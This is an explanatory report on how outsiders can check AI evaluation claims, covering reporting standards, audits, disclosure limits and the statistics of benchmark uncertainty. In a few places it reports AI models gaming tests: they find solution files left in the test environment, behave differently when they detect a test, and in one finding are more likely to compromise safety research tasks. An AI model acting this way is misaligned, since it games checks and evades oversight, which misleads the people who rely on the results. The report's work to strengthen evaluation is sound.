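# Who should be able to check AI evaluation claims

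## What is an evaluation claim, and who relies on it?

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model or system with a set procedure and scoring method. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that evaluators give to different models to compare them. A benchmark might contain a few hundred multiple-choice biology questions or a collection of software bugs to repair. A person or a program marks the model's response to each question or task, called a test item, and the evaluator usually combines the marks into a single figure, such as the percentage of correct answers.

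AI developers publish some of their evaluation results in a model report, which is usually released with the model and often titled "system card" or "model card". The reports that bear most on public safety come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, that leading companies cite these results to support important claims about how much risk a model poses. Several companies have also published a safety framework, a set of rules for which test results trigger which safeguards. Under such a framework, a test score can help determine whether a model goes on sale and with what protections.

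An evaluation claim is a statement about a model's abilities or safety that rests on evaluation results. Two examples are "this model writes better code than the last one" and "this model could not give serious help to someone building a biological weapon". Most people who act on such claims never see the evaluation. How thoroughly they could check a claim depends on how it is structured.

### From a model's answers to a decision

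Take an invented case, with no real model behind it. A developer gives its new model 200 questions about laboratory work with viruses, and the model answers 62% of them correctly. The developer says that this is below the 65% at which it would add safeguards, and releases the model without them. The announcement sounds like one fact, but it has five links:

1. Raw outputs: the 200 answers that the model wrote.
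2. A score: the grader marked 124 answers correct, which is 62%.
3. A statement about ability: the model has only limited practical knowledge of virology.
4. A statement about risk: a model with that much knowledge would not give dangerous help to someone who meant harm.
5. A decision: release without extra safeguards.

A model's raw outputs can misrepresent what it can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes several causes in its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Safeguards may make a model refuse a question. The company hosting the model may be running it in a degraded form because of a bug or a wrong setting. A model may also behave differently when cues in the input suggest a test. The outputs also depend heavily on elicitation, meaning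 the prompting, tools and effort that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's full ability. McCaslin and colleagues add that some model reports give results only for a model with its safeguards switched on, which can make it look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses them. In the invented case, suppose the model refused ten questions that it could have answered correctly. Its true score would then be 134 correct answers, or 67%, and the developer's conclusion would be reversed.

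Scoring can also introduce errors. Many evaluators use a second language model to mark open-ended answers, and the International Network advises them to compare a sample of its marks with human ones. Models also sometimes score points without solving the task, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment. Which errors matter most depends on the claim. A developer advertising its model's skill benefits from a high score, so buyers should worry about inflation. In the invented case, the developer benefits from a low score. The difference between 62% and 65% is only six answers, so wrongly failing six correct answers would be enough to change the outcome, even without the chance variation in any test of this size.

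The step from score to ability is harder to inspect because it requires interpretation. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that people often present benchmark results as direct measurements when they are inferences, because anyone who reads a score as evidence of an ability already assumes a theory of what that ability involves. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. A score of 82% on one of the agent benchmarks it examines does not show 82% of the intended ability, because nobody has established how the score converts into ability. Both points concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk that its users say it measures.

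A single score usually fits several descriptions of what a model can do. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, considers a model that does well on legal questions. Its success could reflect general legal reasoning, skill with questions that supply the relevant text, or just familiarity with patterns from well-known sources. All three fit the test results, but they imply different performance when a lawyer asks for a memo on current law with citations.

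Even a sound statement about a model's ability does not establish how much harm the model could do, because that also depends on who can use it, what else they would need to cause harm, and what protections are in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem how far, if at all, tests of ability can inform decisions about risk. Setting the line at 65% is also a judgement, and a claim that 62% is safe is only as sound as the reasons for that choice. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want model reports to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying ability, and how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release.

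Reynolds argues that checking each link in turn is not enough, because two well-supported findings do not always support a conclusion when combined. A benchmark may show that a model answers set legal questions well, and a law firm may separately show that its lawyers catch most errors in AI-drafted memos. Both findings can be right even if the benchmark results are no guide to the firm's memos. Reynolds also cites a case where such an inference failed in practice. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) based on how they had built them, but a later evaluation measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Part of the difficulty is that no one party observes the whole chain. The developer has the benchmark answers, and the firm knows what happens after its lawyers review the drafts.

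### Five kinds of check

Reading the report is the easiest check, and anyone can do it. A careful reader of the invented developer's report could check whether it gives the number of refusals, the exact version of the model and the reason for the 65% line. Reading can reveal missing information and overstated claims, but it can't show whether what the developer wrote is true.

Recomputing the score takes more material, because an outsider needs every question, answer and mark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) observes that every benchmark run produces this evidence and that evaluators routinely discard it after calculating the total. Its research team built an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 test items to show that publication is practical. With such records, an outsider can find badly written questions or wrong marks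 that the total hides. But recomputing the score doesn't check how the model produced its answers, so it wouldn't reveal that the model had run in a degraded state.

An outsider can catch that fault by rerunning the test, but developers usually don't disclose enough to make that possible. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results and looked for a bare minimum of settings, such as the limit on answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings. Published reruns are also rare, and 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Among the pairings with results from more than one party, 7.2% showed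 a gap of over 5% of the scale. A narrower count covered 181 cases where different organizations had scored the same metric, and 94 of them showed a gap that large. Such gaps don't prove that anyone made a mistake, because settings differ between parties and the 5% threshold doesn't account for chance.

Someone rerunning an evaluation can also run a different test by accident. McCaslin and colleagues mention that, for its report on o3, OpenAI changed a published biology benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but an outsider using the public version would not have been repeating OpenAI's measurement.

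An evaluator can also deliberately run a different test to check whether the score reflects the model's ability. If the model really has limited knowledge of virology, it should also do poorly on new questions from another source. This check requires access to the model but not to the developer's questions. A conflicting result is ambiguous, however, because the two tests may measure different things.

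Some faults cannot be detected from any of this material. The invented developer might have run the test five times and published the lowest score, or set the threshold at 65% after seeing the 62% result. To find that out, someone has to inspect the developer's evidence and conduct through its logs, unpublished results, internal records and staff. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars, and a reader of the published figures could hardly have detected it. Inspection needs the developer's consent or a legal power to compel it. Organized inspection is part of an audit, in which an outside body tests claims or conduct against stated criteria and gives a conclusion that others can rely on.

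### Who relies on the claims

Different readers want different things from the same result. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who run or use evaluations, then drew up profiles of typical readers. A technical evaluator wants to know whether a score is reliable and whether others could reproduce it. A policy official wants to know whether the claim is trustworthy enough for a decision, and what the caveats are. The table expands the list to five groups. Its last column gives the usual options in general terms because the law differs from place to place.

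| Who relies on the claim | Decision they face | Evidence they need | What they can do if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers | Whether to require safeguards, restrict a model or leave it alone | Who ran the test, what the risk threshold rests on, and the main caveats in plain words | Investigate, demand a correction or impose a penalty where the law allows; change the rules |
| Frontier developers | How quickly to release, and how much to spend on safeguards, in view of what rivals claim | Results from the same test under the same settings | Publish contrary results or alert a regulator; they cannot open a rival's records |
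| Downstream developers, who build products on someone else's model | Which model to build on, and what protections to add | Performance on their own tasks, the exact version tested, known failures | Add protections or switch models, at the cost of rebuilding; use any rights in the contract |
| Business customers | Whether to buy, and for which work | Results on data like their own, with the test and metric named | End the contract or seek compensation if its terms allow |
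| Ordinary users | Whether to use a product, and how far to trust its answers | A short statement of what the test covered, who ran it and where the model fails | Stop using it, complain to a consumer authority or, in some cases, sue |

Nearly all of these remedies come after the harm, and they depend on somebody noticing it. An ordinary user who gets one bad answer has little chance of tracing it to a faulty evaluation.

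Frontier developers also rely on evaluation claims, since they have a stake in one another's honesty. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that without credible outside checks, a careful company bears the cost of its precautions while a less careful competitor can make similar claims for less money.

A true claim may not cover what companies further down the chain need to know. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners who build on existing models in fields such as healthcare and legal services. They have to judge how a model performs in their own setting, often on qualities that are hard to define, and traditional benchmarks do not measure this. Buyers of finished products may get even less information. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 factsheets about AI systems that vendors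 had filled in for US local governments. The form asked for performance levels, but 21 factsheets gave no results. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without giving buyers anything they could use to recompute the figure or rerun the test.

### Three answers

One view is that everybody should be able to check evaluation claims, so developers should publish everything. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* comes close to this view, calling for the release of items, responses and marks wherever law and ethics permit. Nobody would then have to trust a gatekeeper. A biologist with no connection to the developer could go through the 200 answers and find the bad marks. But published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having gained the ability being tested. The paper considers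 that problem manageable. Dangerous subject matter is harder to handle, because a full release of the virology questions and correct answers would also reach the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

Another answer is to give different audiences different amounts of information. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, proposes that developers share some information with the general public and reserve sensitive details for trusted groups, including government. It suggests short standardized labels, like those on food, for readers who want only the essentials. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) offers some evidence that short formats help. In its test with 235 developers, compliance experts and ordinary people, all the groups preferred a brief card to a full report, and on average did better work with it in less time. However,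 the card described the risks and benefits of AI uses rather than evaluation results, and a card that is easy to use can still be inaccurate. For the details withheld from the public, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give them to an independent body and print that body's statement in the model report. Someone must still decide who sees what, and developers who decide for themselves can choose to disclose less than before. NTIA found that Meta described the training data of its LLaMA 2 model in much less detail than that of the first LLaMA.

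The remaining answer is to delegate the checking to trusted experts. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone is not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Investors, for example, rely on an auditor to go through a company's invoices. A shared audit would also spare every customer the expense of repeating the same investigation. But people would still have to trust the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe waiting periods before moving between audit and industry jobs. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI models, so they know the work first-hand but also stand to benefit if there is more of it.

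## What do published evaluation reports tell an outside reader?

Suppose the developer in the invented virology case published a single sentence: "The model scored 62%, below our threshold of 65%." A reader could not tell whether the model had refused some questions, whether working virologists would have scored 40% or 90%, or how far the score would move on a second run. To judge the result, the reader needs to know:

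- which version of the model took the test, and which safeguards were on
- what the questions were like, and how many there were
- how hard the testers tried to draw out good answers
- who or what marked the answers
- how a comparison group, such as human experts, did on the same questions
- how uncertain the score is
- what the developer would have done if the score had been higher

Leaving out such context can also make a model look worse than it is. In its 2026 model report *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI gives error rates on harmful content for conversations it chose because its existing models handled them badly. OpenAI warns that these rates don't represent average traffic. Without the warning, a reader would probably think the model fails far more often than it does.

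### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues turned needs like these into the 28 criteria of their STREAM standard.

| Category | Criteria | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to; which scores would rule a worrying ability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | Number and type of questions; who wrote and checked the answer key; who or what marked the answers, and how well the marks agreed |
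| Elicitation | 3 | Exact model version; safeguards in force; prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline (comparison group) | 5 | The human participants' qualifications, scores and working conditions, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk; what evidence would have changed it; expected improvement; time allowed for review; disagreements among staff |

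A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a whole point for meeting its fuller version. For elicitation, the minimum is roughly a list of the prompting methods and tools. Full credit also requires the computing limits, the sampling settings and, if possible, example prompts. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. That bar is arguably too high, since one criterion requires a forecast of the model's performance over the next few months, which helps governments prepare but isn't needed to check an existing result.

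The criteria that link a score to a decision are hard to satisfy after testing. In one of the standard's model answers, a developer tells an outside body before testing that a score below 60% would rule out expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. The developer explains that undergraduate-level novices score 60% and that multiple-choice questions are easier than helping with real experiments. A higher score wouldn't prove danger but would call for more tests. Such a dated statement would show whether the invented developer chose its 65% threshold before or after it saw the 62% score.

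Three lead authors wrote the standard by separately expanding a checklist by their colleague Luca Righetti and then merging their drafts. They took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and frontier AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two real model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response. Consulting the companies made the standard more practical, but it also gave the companies some influence over what they would be expected to disclose.

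McCaslin and colleagues began their standard with chemical and biological benchmarks partly because they lacked the capacity to cover everything. These benchmarks are also common in model reports, governments have long studied the misuse of chemical and biological agents, and developers seem to agree more about danger thresholds here than in most other fields. The team expects the standard to extend fairly easily to cybersecurity. It does not fully cover uplift studies, in which volunteers attempt a task with and without a model's help. This gap matters because many benchmarks are becoming too easy for current models, and developers are turning to uplift studies for stronger evidence.

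STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it in enough detail for readers to see its flaws.

### Three model reports against the standard

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most of the tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting independently, although only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three researchers then discussed the disagreements, settled a few by majority vote, and sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

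Some STREAM criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so the comparison counted 23. For 16 of them, at least one report met the minimum, and for eight of those 16, at least one report met the criterion in full. No report met the remaining seven. Those totals combine the best reporting from all three companies, and the reporting on individual tests was much worse. For its best-documented test, the Gemini report met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria even partially, and the Claude report met 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols but 8 of 22 for one with long-form questions about biological risk.

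The companies often left out different information. For example, all three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with failed laboratory procedures. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a score is, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

Some of these omissions affect what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its charts showed progress without showing how skilled the model was. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (For the virology test, the experts had answered a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

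The o3 report has a subtler problem. OpenAI ran the virology test with one correct option per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no improvement. SecureBio, the biosecurity organization that designed the test, later ran both models on the version it recommends, which requires the model to pick every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have cited SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after the o3 report. But the report could have warned readers that the easier format might limit what the scores showed.

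All three reports lacked, among other things, sample questions, full details of elicitation and a statement of which results would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but published none of them, so outsiders can't tell whether the questions cover simple facts or planning. It published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't say what combination of results would have changed its view of the risk.

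The three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies weren't ignoring it. All three scorers had helped write the standard, and they accept that others could reasonably score some items differently. They picked reports that were among the most detailed of their time. Other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little to compare. Developers disclose even less about AI agents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Of 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

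### Reports from 2026

Reed and colleagues asked for repeat scorings of newer models, but nobody seems to have published a STREAM scoring of a 2026 report. The evidence on recent reports is piecemeal and mixed. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were growing more detailed, but Stanford University (2025) found that transparency had declined since 2024 across the 13 companies in its Foundation Model Transparency Index. Both can be true because the index covers much more than evaluations.

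Some newer reports do supply things that STREAM asks for. A table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* compares the model's safety scores with those of three predecessors and marks which changes since the last one are statistically significant. It shows that the score for handling gore fell from 0.867 to 0.703, and that the fall is unlikely to be chance. OpenAI also discloses that it merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests and renamed another category, so readers comparing these scores with older reports have to allow for the changes.

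Reports from outside evaluators can fill gaps too. In its published assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio states that it tested two pre-release versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the biological content filter switched off, so a reader knows that the filter didn't lower the scores. The report also shows that the model outscored human experts on every knowledge test.

The link between evaluation results and decisions has remained weak in some areas. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, records that Anthropic described its cybersecurity tests in some detail but had set no formal threshold for cybersecurity risk. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic's elicitation but still urged the company to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones.

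The closest thing to a new scoring is *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula. It compares the June 2026 system card with four earlier Anthropic reports and with reports from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal test software, proprietary methods, very large amounts of computing power or settings that the public version of the model doesn't offer. Simula found similar practices at the other two companies, and judged Anthropic the most open about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination (test questions leaking into training data). Because the analysis uses Simula's own approach rather than STREAM's criteria, it can't show whether reporting has improved since 2025.

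### Evaluation Cards

STREAM depends on people reading reports one at a time. Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards to collect published results automatically and show what is missing. To decide what a complete record should contain, they screened 748 papers and extracted 730 recommendations from the 52 they kept. They used their interviews to refine the design. The resulting framework covers an evaluation from design through preparation, execution and publication to later maintenance.

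The system covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and it attaches four signals to their results:

- Reproducibility: does the record include the basic settings needed to rerun the test?
- Completeness: how much of the expected documentation exists for the benchmark?
- Provenance: did the developer or an outsider report the score, and what risks relate to the benchmark?
- Comparability: do scores for the same model differ between sources or setups?

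Readers can choose between two views of the same record. The research view lists each missing setting by name. The default summary view, aimed at officials and other non-technical readers, replaces that list with the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also gives what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and who should use it. The interviewees liked the tool, but Reuel and colleagues have not yet systematically tested how well people understand it.

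The record for OpenAI's GPT-5 brings together 213 results from 19 organizations. OpenAI itself reported 27. Only 11 of the 213 include both basic settings. From the record, a reader can see that three organizations reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, while someone who saw only one of those scores would have no reason to doubt it.

Reuel and colleagues report that, across all 635 benchmarks, the median one had 10.7% of 28 documentation fields filled in. This low figure seems to reflect the database's coverage more than what the benchmarks' creators wrote. The system takes much of this information from automatically generated summaries, which exist for only 211 of the benchmarks. Among the benchmarks in GPT-5's record, those with a summary were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. Some of the settings that the system counts as missing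 may also appear in documents it hasn't collected.

Reuel and colleagues also worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as proof of careful testing, even though the score measures only documentation. They therefore assign no grades or pass marks. Yet the EvalEval Coalition's guide for companies, *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, describes a badge showing the percentage of results that are fully documented and explains how to raise it. Some companies will probably aim for a high percentage, which could still help readers if they reach it by publishing settings and prompts that others can use.

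### Longer reports and checkable reports

One objection to fuller reporting is that it makes documents longer but no easier to check. Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long. In a review titled *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blogger who regularly reads these documents closely admits to skipping parts. If even such a reader skips parts, a busy official will miss a good deal.

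Important results are easy to miss in a document of that size. The report includes a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula acknowledges that Anthropic disclosed this, but argues that it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. Anthropic would get credit for the disclosure on a checklist, with no penalty for the headline.

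McCaslin and colleagues reply that useful detail can be brief. They found that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria, and they supply a three-page template. To avoid inviting padding, they ask specific questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether a report describes how a test was developed. Much of what Reed and colleagues found missing would also take little space. A company could copy the number of questions or the human experts' scores from a benchmark's original paper in a line or two.

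Detail also lets people find and fix mistakes. Two days after publication, Anthropic added a dated list of corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for the two models. One changed the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench from "max" to "high". Anyone trying to reproduce the best score from the original text would have used the wrong setting.

These replies only partly answer the objection. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat a result that depends on private models, software or questions. For those results, a better description helps readers judge whether the method was sensible, but they still have to take the developer's word for the score.

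### What evaluators should hold back

Published detail can also help people who would misuse it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series of guides from members of the International Network, addresses this. It recommends openness by default. Evaluators should state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result including its uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. They are expected to share more detail when the system poses more risk.

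The guidance then names three kinds of material that evaluators should consider withholding. Questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks could help an attacker directly. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show the public how to do the same. Ordinary test questions are harmless in themselves, but publishing them risks contamination. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive the sensitive material under controls, and developers may need it to fix their models. The public should still learn how evaluators built and checked a hazardous test, perhaps through artificial examples.

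Much of the information STREAM calls for falls outside all three groups. The number of questions, the markers' qualifications and the time allowed for review would not help an attacker. Even a sample question can be safe to publish with redactions. One of the standard's examples blacks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but shows the form of the task, the approximate length of the hidden text and the question's relative difficulty.

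Elicitation is especially hard to report in full because the prompts that overcome a model's refusals would help malicious users, and the methods may also have commercial value. Reed and colleagues suspect that this is why no company described them fully. When these details are withheld, STREAM calls for a published statement from an independent body instead. The Canadian guidance lets the evaluator decide what to withhold and calls for no such statement, so a reader might not know whether anyone else had examined the withheld material.

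Publishing a test also creates a risk of gaming, because a developer that has seen the test can train its model to pass it. Reed and colleagues answer that publishing one example carries far less risk than publishing the whole set. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada thinks evaluators must withhold a large share of their questions, since developers can use published ones to generate similar training material. That position is hard to reconcile with the proposal to release every question, response and mark.

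SecureBio, where two of STREAM's authors work, keeps its private tests from developers as well. It gives them only summary statistics, withholds the solutions and forbids them to train on any part of its evaluations. When it considers disclosure appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody can take its findings out of context. These restrictions make it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test, but they also prevent both the developer and the public from rechecking SecureBio's marking question by question.

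## How uncertain is a reported result?

Even if the developer in the invented virology case documents its test perfectly, the 62% could still differ from the model's real success rate. Part of the difference is sampling error, the chance variation that arises because the developer asked only 200 of the questions it could have asked, and because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. Statisticians can estimate the size of this error from the results, but not the size of a fault that pushes the score in one direction, such as a wrong answer key. Asking more questions of the same kind won't shrink such a fault, and a confidence interval doesn't account for it.

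Benchmark creators often don't report even the uncertainty that statistics can measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The methods were not new when Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, collected them for this field in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the source of most of the formulas below. Official guidance came later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026 and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now tells outside evaluators to report standard errors or intervals with their results.

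### Sampling error in the 62% score

The standard error of a score is roughly the distance by which chance alone typically separates the measured score from the true one. For questions that a grader marks right or wrong, it is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. In the invented case, 0.62 × 0.38 is 0.2356. Dividing by 200 gives 0.00118, and the square root of that is 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so here it runs from about 55% to 69%. If the developer repeated the exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate.

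The 65% threshold is well inside the interval, so the result doesn't establish whether the model is above or below it. A model with a true rate of exactly 65% would get 124 or fewer questions right about one time in five. For the whole interval to fall below 65%, the developer would have needed a score of 58% or lower on 200 questions, or a score of 62% on about 1,000. A cautious safety framework could compare the threshold with the top of the interval instead of the score itself, which would give developers a reason to run larger tests.

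The "true rate" can mean two things. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 announcement of a technical report, NIST separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). The invented developer's claim is about knowledge of virology, so it needs generalized accuracy, and the formula above is suitable. For benchmark accuracy, the same formula gives too wide an interval because it allows for luck in the choice of questions even though the questions are fixed. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on similar questions in general. A reader who sees a narrow interval should check which accuracy it describes.

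Repeating a test averages out a model's inconsistency on each question, but it can't make up for having few questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from trivial to impossible, asking every question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds in this example. How much repeats help depends on the test. NIST found that a set of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one using simple tables and the other formal logic, but answered individual questions more consistently on the table task. Repeats would therefore help more on the logic task.

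A dishonest developer could also exploit the variation between runs. With the spread of difficulty in Miller's example, scores on repeated runs of a 200-question test would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. A developer that ran the test five times and published only the lowest score would, on average, understate the model's performance on those questions by a little over 3 points. It might report 62% instead of 65%, for example, and the published confidence interval would look normal.

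### Questions that come in groups

The formula for the standard error holds only if the questions are independent. Suppose the 200 virology questions cover 40 laboratory scenarios, with five questions about each. A model that misinterprets a scenario will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so those five answers provide less information than answers to five unrelated questions.

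This happened in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The agent built on the model GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems when it could search the web and 26 when it couldn't. Chandra and colleagues trace most of the difference to a set of linked problems, where the agent with web access made an early sign error and carried it through the rest.

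Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group. When the groups are of equal size, it comes down to multiplying the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. The reason is that each question has m − 1 partners, and each partner adds ρ times the ordinary variance. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the variance rises 2.2 times. The standard error grows by the square root of 2.2, from 3.4 points to 5.1, and the interval widens to about 52% to 72%. The 200 questions are worth about 91 independent ones.

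The size of the correction has to be estimated from data. When Miller applied it to Anthropic models, the standard error grew by only 10% on one reading-comprehension benchmark, RACE-H, but tripled on another, DROP. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which poses the same mathematics problems in several languages. Without the individual marks, a reader can still work out the worst case from the number of groups. If the five answers in each group were either all right or all wrong, the developer would in effect have asked 40 questions, and the interval would run from about 47% to 77%.

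### Comparing two models

Now suppose a second model scores 66% on the same 200 questions, and ignore the grouping for simplicity. A reader who has only the two totals can combine the standard errors:

standard error of the difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

The two scores have standard errors of 3.4 and 3.3 points, so the standard error of the difference between them is 4.8 points. The second model leads by 4 points, with an interval from about −5 to 13. Since that interval includes zero, the totals don't show that the second model is better.

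Someone with the mark for every question can do a paired comparison, which removes much of the luck in the choice of questions because both models faced the same ones. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, add nothing to the measured lead. Let b be the number that only the second model got right and c the number that only the first got right. The standard error of the lead is then approximately

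√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

The totals of 124 and 132 correct answers mean that b and c differ by 8, but they don't determine how often the models disagreed. The table shows how much the frequency of disagreement matters.

| What the reader has | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for the 4-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| Totals only | 4.8 points | −5 to 13 points |
| Individual marks, with 46 disagreements (27 to 19) | 3.4 points | −3 to 11 points |
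| Individual marks, with 12 disagreements (10 to 2) | 1.7 points | 1 to 7 points |

The published scores are the same in all three cases, but in the last one the evidence favours the second model. This is a good practical reason to release the mark for each question, even where a developer has to withhold the questions themselves.

Pairing can also make a published ranking look weaker. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46. Astra solved every problem that Opus solved, so they disagreed on three. If two equally good models disagreed on three problems, one of them would solve all three a quarter of the time. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each condition to save time and money, and they ask readers to keep the resulting uncertainty in mind.

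### When a test finds no failures

Many safety claims rest on tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a developer tries 300 times to get a model to give dangerous help, and the model refuses every time. Putting a failure rate of zero into the standard error formula gives an uncertainty of zero, which is absurd. (The formula is also unreliable near 100%. For Astra's 49 out of 50 it gives an interval that extends past 100%, while a method designed for extreme scores gives roughly 90% to just under 100%.)

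A run of 300 attempts with no failures is compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with a failure rate of up to about 1%. If each attempt independently has a probability q of failing, the chance of no failures in 300 is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when q is 0.0099, and at higher failure rates a clean run is even less likely. For any run with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit.

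A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million such requests. The developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one in 10,000. That bound would still apply only to requests like the ones tested, and a determined attacker will look for a request that the developer didn't think of. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten requests also provide much less evidence than 300 different requests.

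### Weak elicitation and leaked questions

None of these calculations would show that the tester had failed to bring out the model's ability. On one of the physics problems, for example, Opus repeatedly hit its limit on output length and returned no valid answer when it had web access, but it solved the problem without web access. In a test of 50 problems, one such failure lowers the score by two percentage points.

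The number of attempts can matter far more. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues gave models four tries at each question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 78.7% on their corrected version of the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written problems, but it solved 91.4% of the questions at least once. A customer who relies on the first answer needs the average. Someone judging whether the model could help an attacker should look at the higher figure as well, because an attacker can try again, though they would still have to recognize the right answer.

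Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, the prompts may suit those questions and little else. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions to adjust the prompts and the other 20–30% for the score. On a small test, this leaves too few questions for a precise score. In the invented case, it might leave 40, and a score near 62% would then have an interval of about 47% to 77%.

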